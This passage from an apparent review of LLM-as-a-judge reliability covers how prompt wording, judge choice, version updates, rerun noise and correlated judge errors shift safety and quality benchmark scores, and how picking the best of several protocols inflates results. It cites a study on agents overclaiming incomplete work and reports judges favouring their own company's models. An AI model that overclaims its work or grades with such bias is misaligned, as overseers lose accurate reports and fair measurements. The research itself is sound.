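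Leniency also depends on the system being evaluated. Suppose a judge accepts 3% of wrong answers and rejects 3% of correct ones. If a system gets 70% of the questions wrong, 70% of the judge's errors will be false positives. If a system gets 30% wrong, 30% of the errors will be false positives, although the judge has not changed. Reporting the two error rates separately would avoid this problem. Leniency also becomes erratic when errors are rare. GPT-5.5's leniency of 0% on the questions where judges nearly agreed is based on five errors.

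### Correct labels that came from the judges

The 96.5% accuracy is hard to interpret because most of the correct labels came from the judges themselves. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed, which settled 553 of the 600 items (429 of them unanimously). They resolved the other 47 by hand.

This method sets a lower limit on average accuracy. Every design is automatically right on the 429 unanimous items, and the designs average at least 90% accuracy on the next 124. Even if every judge had been wrong on all of the remaining 47, average accuracy would have been about 90%. Accuracy on those 47 items was 64.4%. That figure understates overall accuracy because these items are the hardest to grade, but they account for 1,004 of the 1,267 recorded errors.

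The unanimous labels are probably mostly right, because the judges had a reference answer to check against. But a mistake that all the judges share would count as a correct verdict, so the 96.5% partly measures how well the judges agree.

The labels also complicate the leniency result. The long prompt instructed the judge to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to fail a response with a critical error even if its final answer looked plausible. Only a third of the designs used this prompt, so a majority of the other designs could outvote them. On the items with near-agreement, about 139 of the 159 errors made with long prompts were rejections of answers labelled correct. Some of these rejections may have followed the long prompt's stricter definition of correctness, so the drop in leniency doesn't show that more detail alone makes a judge harsher.

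Switching between default and low reasoning effort made little difference to accuracy (96.5% and 96.4%, respectively) or leniency (69.2% and 66.9%). It still changed 2.0% of individual verdicts, compared with 2.5% for changing the prompt and 4.1% for changing the judge model. Without reruns under identical settings, we can't tell how much of each figure is noise. If the 2.0% is mostly noise, the prompt itself changes few verdicts, and most of its effect on leniency comes from a few difficult items.

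### Criteria, reference answers and repeated samples

More detailed prompts improved accuracy only slightly here, but even the minimal prompt included a reference answer. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judging without one. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B rated answers from 1 to 5 on BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark with hand-written criteria for each task. The table shows how well their ratings, averaged over five samples per answer, correlated with human ratings.

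| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing both the criteria and the reference answers caused a larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each alone (0.179 versus 0.103 for GPT-4o). The two therefore seem to partly substitute for each other. Describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five, so descriptions of the middle scores may add little.

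GPT-4o's scores stayed almost as consistent across its five samples, even though they agreed much less with people's. Krippendorff's alpha for the samples (1 means perfect agreement) fell only from 0.908 with full instructions to 0.896 with neither, so checking repeatability would not have revealed the problem.

Reasoning before scoring mattered only when the prompt gave little guidance. When the prompt included criteria and a reference answer, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.666 with reasoning and 0.664 without. When it included neither, the correlations were 0.487 and 0.422. This may help explain the mixed results on reasoning in head-to-head comparisons, because those studies gave their judges different amounts of guidance.

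Sampling is another choice that papers often mention only in passing. A single rating at GPT-4o's most deterministic setting had a correlation of 0.635. Using the most common of five sampled ratings raised it to 0.647, and using their mean raised it to 0.666. Averaging five ratings instead of using one therefore added 0.031, about as much as adding a reference answer to the criteria, but it takes five times as many calls. Wang and colleagues also got better results with the mean than with the most likely verdict.

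### Twelve prompts for one safety benchmark

A safety judge usually has no reference answer, and "harmful" is harder to define than "correct". Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much the judge's prompt matters, using the 400 text requests in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that measures whether models comply with harmful requests. Six models gave one response to each request, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all of the responses, including its own.

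Zhang wrote 12 judge prompts, with three wordings for each of four conditions. The conditions varied whether the judge assessed the response claim by claim or as a whole, and whether the prompt gave the judge an expert persona or used neutral language. All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour. The table shows the share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful.

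| Condition | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert persona | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Claim by claim, neutral | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Overall, expert persona | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Overall, neutral | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

The rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. Rewording the prompt alone changed it by up to 20.1 points within one condition. If a regulator required models to stay below 20%, DeepSeek V3 would pass with three of the prompts and fail with nine.

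The third wording gave the highest rate in every row, so the wording effect is not random. The three wordings averaged 24.3%, 18.6% and 35.8% over the four conditions. Switching from claim-by-claim to overall assessment raised the average by only 7.2 points, and removing the persona raised it by 2.1. Zhang suggests that phrases such as "seasoned content safety specialist" made the judge stricter, but the neutral versions show the same pattern without a persona. The cause may be the user messages sent with these system prompts, but the paper only describes those messages and does not print them.

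Rerun noise is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Zhang did not repeat any setup, but random changes in individual verdicts mostly cancel out over 400 responses. The smallest result, a 2.1-point variation in GPT-4.1's harmful rate, amounts to only about eight responses and could be mostly noise.

#### The copyright items

A quarter of the requests are for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, and these produced most of the variation. Across all six models, the harmful rate on the 100 copyright items varied by 39.6 points between prompts. In the other six categories, it varied by 0 to 5.4 points.

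Based on the published figures, copyright items account for an estimated four-fifths or so of the range in the overall harmful rate. Averaged over the six models, that rate ran from 5.7% to 17.6%, a range of 11.9 points. The copyright items can contribute at most a quarter of 39.6, or 9.9 points. The other categories can contribute at most 2.7 points, even if they all reached their extremes under the same two prompts. The share for DeepSeek V3 is unknown because Zhang does not break down the categories by model.

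Zhang attributes the copyright result to responses whose harmfulness is debatable, such as paraphrases of protected text. The definition of harm as "specific, actionable information" probably contributes too. It fits instructions for making a weapon reasonably well, but a verse of a song is not actionable in any obvious sense, so it is unclear how the judge should apply the definition.

For copyright requests, Mazeika and colleagues' HarmBench uses a program instead of a judge model. The program compares hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the text to detect whether a response reproduces the protected work. The 24-point range therefore does not measure the uncertainty in official HarmBench scores. It is better evidence about evaluations that apply one general harm prompt to every category, where a single category that the prompt fits poorly can dominate the result.

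Mazeika and colleagues had found a similar problem in earlier safety tests that searched responses for particular phrases. Changing only how many tokens the tested model could generate altered the measured success rate of attacks by up to 30%, so they fixed the limit at 512 tokens.

#### Rankings and missing human labels

The order of the six models was much more stable than their scores. Kendall's tau between the rankings from two prompts averaged 0.89, which means that two prompts disagreed, on average, about the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 prompts, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for the lowest.

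The ranking of the closest models did change with the prompt. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under nine prompts, a lower rate under two, and the same rate under one. When Zhang resampled the requests, the order of these two models depended on the prompt in 83.6% of samples. A single prompt would be enough to support the claim that MiniMax M2 is safer than DeepSeek V3, but not a claim that either GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 is safer than the other.

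No one labelled the responses by hand, so the experiment cannot show which prompt is most accurate. The lenient prompt's 13.3% could be about right and the strict prompt's 37.5% a large overcount, or the strict prompt could be catching harmful responses that the lenient one misses. If every response has one correct label, the two prompts' error rates must add up to at least 24.2%, so at least one prompt must be wrong on 12% or more of the responses. Human labels for the disputed responses would show which prompt is wrong more often. They might also show that people disagree about the copyright items, in which case no prompt wording could settle how to label them.

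### Whether the prompt or the judge model matters more

Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the judge model the dominant source of variation in both of their tasks, while Zhang finds that wording alone produces about as much variation as changing the judge. Their numbers conflict less than these conclusions do.

In the rating tasks, changing the scale shifted the average rating by 0.13 points, changing the model by 0.11 and changing the prompt's level of detail by 0.10. The model had the largest effect only when the problematic −3 to 3 scale was excluded. In the grading task, however, the model clearly had the largest effect.

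Zhang's comparison of judge models changes the prompt wording along with the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the first two claim-by-claim wordings, MiniMax M2 the first two overall wordings, and GLM-5 the third wording of each type. GLM-5 called 14.2% of responses harmful, compared with 7.9% for Claude and 8.6% for MiniMax. In the main experiment, however, Claude averaged 17.0% on the third wordings, so GLM-5 was about 3 points more lenient than Claude on the same prompts. MiniMax was also about 3 points more lenient than Claude on the prompts it handled. On average, the change of judge mattered much less than the change of wording.

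*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) had four open-weight judges each use nine prompting strategies to rate translations, summaries and answers in 27 languages. Across the 1.07 million scores, the judge model accounted for 8.7% of the variance and the prompting strategy for 1.2%. The interaction between them accounted for another 5.6%, as a strategy raised one judge's scores and lowered another's.

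The seven-to-one ratio understates how much the prompt matters to someone who has already chosen a judge. With the judge fixed, changing the prompting strategy involves both the strategy's average effect and its interaction with the judge, which together account for roughly 6.8% of the variance. The corresponding figure for changing the judge with the strategy fixed is 14.3%, so the fairer ratio is about two to one. Part of the interaction comes from Gemma 3 27B, which scored correct answers at an average of 2.29 out of 5 under the simplest prompt, far below the other judges, but was in line with them under other strategies.

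The table puts the studies side by side.

| Study | Effect of changing the prompt | Effect of changing the judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff, toxicity | 0.15 points on average | 0.15 points on average |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff, grading | 2.5% of verdicts | 4.1% of verdicts |
| Yamauchi and colleagues | Correlation with people falls by 0.18 or 0.30 without criteria and reference | Gap of 0.03 with both, 0.14 with neither |
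| Zhang | Average harmful rate from 5.7% to 17.6% | About 3 points |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | About 7% of variance | About 14% of variance |

These results depend heavily on which options each study included. Ten judge models from different companies can differ more than Zhang's three. Removing the criteria and the reference answer, as Yamauchi and colleagues did, is a bigger change than adding examples to a prompt that already includes the correct answer. A study that varies only the judge can't detect a prompt effect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between judges dominate the variance on the AILuminate safety benchmark, and the interpretation of that finding likewise depends on what the study varied.

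The prompt's effect also depends on the task. It has a small effect on accuracy when the judge is given a reference answer, because this leaves little to interpret. But if the prompt has to define what is being measured, such as harm in a copyright request, a change in wording can change what the judge measures.

A researcher also cannot settle on one prompt and then swap judges freely. When Mehrabi and colleagues ranked the strategies by the average score each produced, the rankings from different judges were almost unrelated for question answering, with mean correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. The effect of the prompt also varied in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on AI agents' use of software tools. Replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction cut Qwen3 32B's agreement with the correct labels by 4.8 to 6.5 points when it judged Llama 3.3 70B. With a different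 judge and a different model under evaluation, the effect changed in size and, on hard tasks, in direction.

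## Replication with the same judge and with other judges

Some of the experiments above could not separate the effect of a new prompt or judge from noise, because nobody had run the old setup twice. Rerunning an unchanged setup measures that noise, while judging the same answers with another model tests whether a conclusion depends on the choice of judge.

### Why temperature zero does not fix the output

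A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At temperature zero it always picks the token it scores highest, so the same request should always produce the same text, but with hosted models it often doesn't. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists three likely causes from earlier work. First, computers round after each addition, so the last digits of a sum depend on the order of the additions, and a server that handles many requests in one batch may change that order when the batch size changes. Second, many large models contain specialised sub-networks called experts, and which expert processes a token can depend on the other requests in the batch. Third, the provider may run the same request on different hardware at different times.

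The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. But a judge that reasons first may write hundreds of tokens before its verdict, and one different word can change the reasoning that follows. This may partly explain why Yorke's label-only judge was so much steadier than the default one. Ayyagari had access only to the judges' outputs, and so measured the effect without establishing which cause produced it.

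Researchers can't set the temperature to zero on some newer models. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) used five judges, and three of them (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) accept no temperature setting.

### Ten runs of three benchmarks

Ayyagari had four judges grade the same stored answers ten times each, at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform. The answers came from ten candidate models in four families, responding to the prompts from Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main judge, and the other three were Claude models. The experiment cost about $5,000.

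| Judge | Arena-Hard verdicts that differ between two runs | AlpacaEval verdicts that differ | MT-Bench leads that change | Mean MT-Bench mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% | 7.64 |

The MT-Bench column shows how often two candidates' relative standing (ahead, behind or level) on a first-turn question changed between runs. Sonnet 4.6 did not finish AlpacaEval.

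These rates are well below the 21.2% that Yorke measured for GPT-4.1. The choice of candidates probably explains much of the gap. Yorke picked two closely matched models, while Ayyagari's Arena-Hard runs compared mostly 2025 models with an early GPT-4, which should leave few close calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. This disagreement rate was similar for all four judges (34% to 40%), so they differed mainly in how many comparisons received inconsistent verdicts.

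Haiku's near-perfect repeatability may partly reflect caching, which lets a provider return a stored reply instead of running the model again. Ayyagari did not disable it. Full caching would have produced no changes at all, but partial caching could have made any of these judges look more consistent than it is.

Most of the noise disappeared from the totals. No candidate switched between winning and losing against the baseline under any judge, and each judge kept the same model in first place in all ten runs. With Gemini as the judge, the top three and the top five also contained the same models every time. Sonnet 4.5's Arena-Hard top three changed in 51% to 62% of the pairs of runs, depending on how exact ties are broken. Haiku changed about one Arena-Hard verdict in 800, but its top five changed in at least 36% of the pairs of runs because two candidates were almost tied for fifth place.

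### Why more reruns would not settle the ranking

Ayyagari then tested how many neighbouring models on each leaderboard could be distinguished. Each of 20,000 bootstrap draws resampled the prompts and took one of the ten runs for each prompt. A pair counted as unresolved if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the draws. Of the nine neighbouring pairs among the ten candidates, two to seven were unresolved, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

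| Judge and benchmark | Unresolved pairs, prompts vary | Unresolved pairs, runs vary | Unresolved pairs, both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Arena-Hard | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Arena-Hard | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Arena-Hard | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Arena-Hard | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AlpacaEval | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, AlpacaEval | 2 | 0 | 2 |
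| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AlpacaEval | 4 | 2 | 4 |

A perfectly repeatable judge would leave almost as many pairs unresolved, because the number of prompts is the main limit. In a rough calculation where every verdict is a win or a loss and two runs disagree on a share f of them, rerun noise contributes f/2 to the variance of one verdict. For Gemini on Arena-Hard, that is about 0.025. The total variance of a verdict is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for a candidate that wins 80% of the time. With 500 prompts, the standard error of one run is then about 1.8 points, and averaging unlimited reruns would only reduce it to 1.6.

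Rerun noise matters somewhat more in comparisons between two candidates. Both answered the same prompts, so some of the prompt-to-prompt variation cancels out, but the noise in their separate verdicts does not. This fits the middle column, where rerun noise alone leaves three or four Arena-Hard pairs unresolved, though the limited set of prompts would have left most of those pairs unresolved anyway.

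Applied work outside the leaderboards shows a similar pattern. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify how 774 agent runs reported incomplete work, then repeated every classification eight times. All eight agreed on 91.1% of the runs, and every headline rate varied by less than one percentage point. But the disagreements clustered on the line between an explicit overclaim and a merely misleading report, the distinction the paper's main result depends on.

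### How many votes one verdict needs

Where individual verdicts matter, a researcher can ask the judge several times and take the majority. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested how far this helps. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compared 29 pairs of strong, similar answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question went against the majority. The median was lower, at 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because a minority of very unstable questions raised the average considerably.

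The 13.6% is the share of verdicts that go against the majority, while Ayyagari's percentages measure how often two runs disagree, so the figures are not directly comparable. If a judge prefers one answer in 80% of runs, 20% of its verdicts go against the majority, but two runs picked at random disagree 32% of the time. An average of 13.6% against the majority corresponds to a disagreement rate between 13.6% and about 24%. The study that reported the 13.6% also randomised the answer order on every trial. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but would still split close to 50–50 under this design, so the 13.6% includes position bias as well as noise. At temperature zero, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

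A single verdict matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. Three votes raised this to about 90% and eleven to 95%. These are averages over all the questions, and the unstable half needed 15 votes to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%. This follows from probability, since a judge that picks one answer 60% of the time will produce an eleven-vote majority for it only about 75% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 votes. The majority verdict on such a question is probably not worth having, because a 60–40 split mostly shows that the judge barely distinguishes between the two answers.

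Voting also shows only which verdict the judge usually gives. After 50 votes each, the two judges preferred the same answer on only 22 of the 29 questions, although both come from OpenAI.

### A repeatable judge can be repeatably wrong

Norman and colleagues reran 16 judges three to five times with caching disabled and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, like Qwen 3 8B, was repeatable but biased. Its test-retest reliability was 0.988, but position A's share of wins was 12.5 points away from one half.

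They also tested the judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons that each have an objectively correct choice. They measured agreement with the correct choices using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.289, third from last among 21 judges. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, so a judge's good performance on one kind of task is weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

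*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) adds that most reliability tests check only that a judge's verdict stays the same when something irrelevant changes. A valid judge must also change its verdict when a small edit alters what the judge is supposed to measure, for example when a claim that a method may help in one case becomes a claim that it helps in every case. Rerunning a judge that misses such an edit won't reveal the problem, because the judge will miss it every time.

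### Fifteen expected orderings under other judges

Ayyagari also used the stored verdicts to check 15 model orderings that readers would expect. Seven follow from how companies position their own models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 above Claude Haiku 4.5. Two place a newer generation above an older one, four come from public leaderboards, and two were Ayyagari's guesses. The check measures the robustness of plausible claims rather than the replication rate of the literature, because the orderings are not published results.

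With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 12 of the 15 orderings held in all ten runs. Only eight held in every run with every judge. The table shows the other seven, with the number of runs out of ten that supported the expected order.

| Expected order | Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 above Claude Haiku 4.5 | Arena-Hard | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
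| Llama 4 Maverick above Llama 3.3 70B | AlpacaEval | 6 | 10 | 10 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash above Flash-Lite | AlpacaEval | 10 | 0 | 9 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 above Claude Opus 4.1 | Arena-Hard | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3 235B | Arena-Hard | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B above Qwen3-Next 80B | AlpacaEval | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 above Qwen3 235B | AlpacaEval | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

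The count of eight understates how much the judges agree. An ordering fails if a single run of a single judge goes the other way, so adding judges can only lower the number of orderings that survive. Ten survive if each judge is represented by the majority of its runs. In the last two rows, the judges all agree with one another but contradict the expectation. The contradiction in the last row depends on answer length, because Opus 4.5's answers were about 43% shorter than Qwen's.

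The three rows in the middle are the real disagreements between judges. In one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only judge that places Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3 235B. It may be favouring its own answers, but an output limit had cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and judges may differ in how they treat unfinished answers. Self-preference is hard to establish even when answers are complete. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge may choose its own answer because it gets the question wrong, and might make the same choice whoever had written the answer. They estimate that accounting for this confound could reduce the measurement error in such studies by 89.6%.

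The effect of a new judge on the ranking also depends on the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 ordered about 8 of the 45 candidate pairs differently on Arena-Hard (Kendall's tau of 0.64) but only about one pair on AlpacaEval (0.96). The truncated answers may explain some of that difference, since they barely affected AlpacaEval.

### New versions of the same judge

Sometimes the judge changes only because the provider has released a new version. Ayyagari planned to include an older version of Gemini Pro, but it was no longer available by the time of the main experiment. Anyone hoping to repeat a result from that judge has to use a different one.

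Zhang and Yang (2026) measured the effect of such a replacement in a preregistered study, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. They then compared each version's top 30% of proposals, a selection that a funder or an automated research system might make.

| Judge versions | Change in average score (standard deviations) | Kendall's tau between versions | Top 30% that changed |
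|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.613 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, not distinguishable from zero | 0.506 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.175 | 59% |

Gemma's average barely changed, but more than a third of the selected proposals were different. A researcher who compared only the averages would have concluded that the two versions were interchangeable. Some of the difference in selections is random variation between runs, since the judges ran at temperature 0.6.

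The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its top 30% depends largely on how the ties are broken. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and it could tell sound proposals from flawed ones when asked to list defects, so only the conversion into a number had stopped working. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, so the failure is specific to this version with this prompt.

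A newer or larger judge isn't reliably more accurate either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets. Of 18 steps from one model to the next, only two brought a statistically significant improvement after correction for multiple tests. Both improvements came from moving from Qwen3's smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) to the next size up, each on a different dataset. On PandaLM, a set of general-purpose comparisons, the smallest Qwen3 agreed with the human labels 77.9% of the time and the largest 76.9%. No judge was best on all four datasets.

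### A preregistered test across companies

A researcher without human labels may check a result by repeating the evaluation with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested whether that check works, using 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which the visitor had picked a winner. The answers came from nine systems, which formed 33 pairs. Five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google evaluated each comparison with the answers in both orders, and Han and Kim counted conflicting verdicts as ties. They fixed four hypotheses in advance.

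| Hypothesis | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree with voters on single comparisons but rank the systems alike | Median kappa below 0.6 and median tau above 0.8 | 0.22 and 0.67, so not supported |
| Conclusions that two companies' judges share match the voters more often than one judge's conclusions | Difference above zero | 90% against 80%, so supported |
| A judge needs at most twice as many verdicts as there are human votes needed | Median ratio of 2 or less | Held for four of five judges |
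| Judges disagree with the voter on the same comparisons | More often than if they were independent | 15.8% against 3.5%, so supported |

A "conclusion" means that one system's win rate against another differs from 50% by more than 1.96 standard errors. The human votes gave a conclusion for 23 of the 33 pairs. The table below shows how many of these 23 pairs each judge also gave a conclusion for, and how many of those conclusions matched the human votes.

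| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Conclusions | Matching the voters | Same outcome in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 23 | 22 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 23 | 22 | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 19 | 17 | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 17 | 15 | 86.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 14 | 7 | 80.7% |

The kappas are low partly because of the study's design. Han and Kim left out comparisons where the visitor had voted for a tie, but the judges could still return one. Ties made up 12% to 22% of the judges' outcomes, and each counts as a disagreement. The rankings don't have this problem, and they varied widely. Flash-Lite and Haiku each ordered 2 of the 36 possible pairs of systems differently from the voters, while Sonnet and Opus each reversed 6 pairs and Luna reversed 15.

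#### What a second judge added

The replication test used only the three inexpensive judges, one from each company. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached a conclusion on all 23 pairs, and both matched the voters on the same 22. Checking Haiku's results with Flash-Lite therefore added nothing, because it confirmed all of them, including the mistake.

The results with Luna support the hypothesis. On its own, Luna matched the voters on only 7 of its 14 conclusions, about as well as a coin toss. Requiring a second judge (either of the other two) to reach the same conclusion kept all seven that matched and removed six of the seven that didn't.

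But the same check made the results worse for a researcher who had started with Haiku. Requiring Luna's agreement cut Haiku's 23 conclusions to eight. It threw out 15 that matched the voters and kept the only one that did not, so the share that matched fell from 96% to 88%. The average gain of ten percentage points hides these opposite effects. Without human labels, a researcher can't tell which situation they are in, because agreement between Haiku and Luna looks the same as agreement between Haiku and Flash-Lite.

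These findings rest on 23 comparisons and one poor judge. Luna also ran with its reasoning switched off, while Opus and Sonnet used a little, so its poor performance may be due to the setting rather than the model. The study also departed from its registered plan, which included a sixth judge, an open-weight model. Han and Kim dropped it after seeing the results for the three Anthropic judges. They disclose this timing and give the practical reason that they did not open another hosting account.

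#### Why more verdicts did not help the weaker judges

Han and Kim also drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts to see how many a judge needs to reliably pick the same winner as the full set of human votes. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the 23 pairs, while 8 pairs needed at least 50 human votes. A judge's verdicts can therefore be less noisy than individual human votes. Sonnet did not reliably pick the voters' winner at any of these sample sizes on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16.

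That pattern suggests consistent preferences more than noise. When Anthropic's systems were compared with other companies' systems, Luna favoured Anthropic's by an average of 24.5 points more than the voters did. The voters had placed the three Claude models seventh, eighth and ninth, so a preference that large would change the whole ranking. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite also favoured their own companies' systems, but Haiku marked Anthropic's down.

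The votes record what visitors liked, so a judge that put more weight on correctness than the visitors did would agree with them less. These results therefore don't show that Luna or Opus was wrong about the answers. Han and Kim raise this difference in weighting as a possible reason why the two larger Anthropic judges did worse than Haiku, but they can't test it with their data.

### When judges share the same errors

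If two judges made mistakes independently, their agreement would be strong evidence. Suppose each picks the wrong answer 20% of the time. Both would be wrong on 4% of comparisons and both right on 64%, so only about 6% of their shared verdicts would be wrong. If their errors have a correlation of φ and each has an error rate of e, that share becomes

(e² + φe(1 − e)) / (1 − 2e(1 − e)(1 − φ))

With φ = 0.39 it is about 13%, and with φ = 1 it is 20%, the same as for one judge.

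The value of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 items from a language test. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For k judges with an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

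For the nine judges this gives 2.18. Adding judges of the same kind could not raise that figure above 1/φ, about 2.6. The majority of the nine was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02% if they had been independent.

Choosing judges from different companies barely reduced the correlation between them, which averaged 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result also held on RewardBench, where the nine judges compared two answers and were together worth 1.99 independent votes.

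Repeated votes from one judge are even less independent. Yang and colleagues sampled each Qwen3 judge several times on LLMBar and found that the errors in samples from the same judge had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. Five votes from the smallest model raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Han and Kim's fourth hypothesis looks like the same finding, but their evidence for shared error is weaker. All three inexpensive judges disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the comparisons where none of them declared a tie. Each comparison had only one voter, so the figure would be the same if the judges were always right and 15.8% of voters chose the worse answer. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team with the same problem, in which the voter agreed with twelve unanimous judges only 60.6% of the time. Kohli's labels are much more reliable because each is the majority vote of 100 people. Even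 on the items where at least 80% of those people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes.

Shared errors distort a comparison between systems less if they affect both systems equally. Haiku and Flash-Lite were far from perfect on single comparisons, but 22 of their 23 conclusions still matched the voters'. Shared errors do more damage when the judges have a common bias that favors one system, such as a bias toward long answers. Additional judges with the same bias will then confirm the result. In Ayyagari's experiment, all three judges with AlpacaEval results ranked Qwen3-Next 80B above the larger Qwen3 235B in each of their ten runs, both before and after a correction for length. Those 30 runs clearly show which model these judges prefer, but people might still prefer the other one.

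## How far selective choice can push a result

The experiments so far measured the effect of changing a protocol, whether it raised or lowered the result. A researcher who tries several protocols and reports only the most favourable result gains more than the average change. The extra gain depends mainly on how many protocols they try and how widely the scores vary.

### The expected gain from the best of K attempts

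Suppose a candidate would average a score of θ over all the protocols a researcher might use. Each attempt gives θ + σZ, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the protocol noise. If the researcher makes K independent attempts, the chance that all of them stay below θ + σz is Φ(z)^K, where Φ is the normal distribution function. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the best attempt, and its mean gives the expected gain:

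gain = σ · m_K, where m_K = ∫ z · K · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

Here φ is the normal density, and m_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws.

| Attempts (K) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier (m_K) | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

With 27 attempts, the researcher can expect to report a score two standard deviations too high. Going from 27 attempts to 100 adds only another half a standard deviation.

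Researchers can improve a result slightly by rerunning one setup and reporting the best score. Yorke's three unchanged runs had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the best of 27 such runs should score about 1.4 points above the average. Changing the prompt can improve the result far more. Zhang's 12 judge prompts gave DeepSeek V3 an average harmful rate of 26.2%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The multiplier for 12 attempts is 1.63, so the formula predicts that the most favorable prompt will give a rate 14.3 points below the average. The lowest observed rate was 13.3%, or 12.9 points below the average.

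The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true when they all use the same stored answers. If every pair of attempts has a correlation of ρ, each draw splits into a part that all attempts share and a part of its own:

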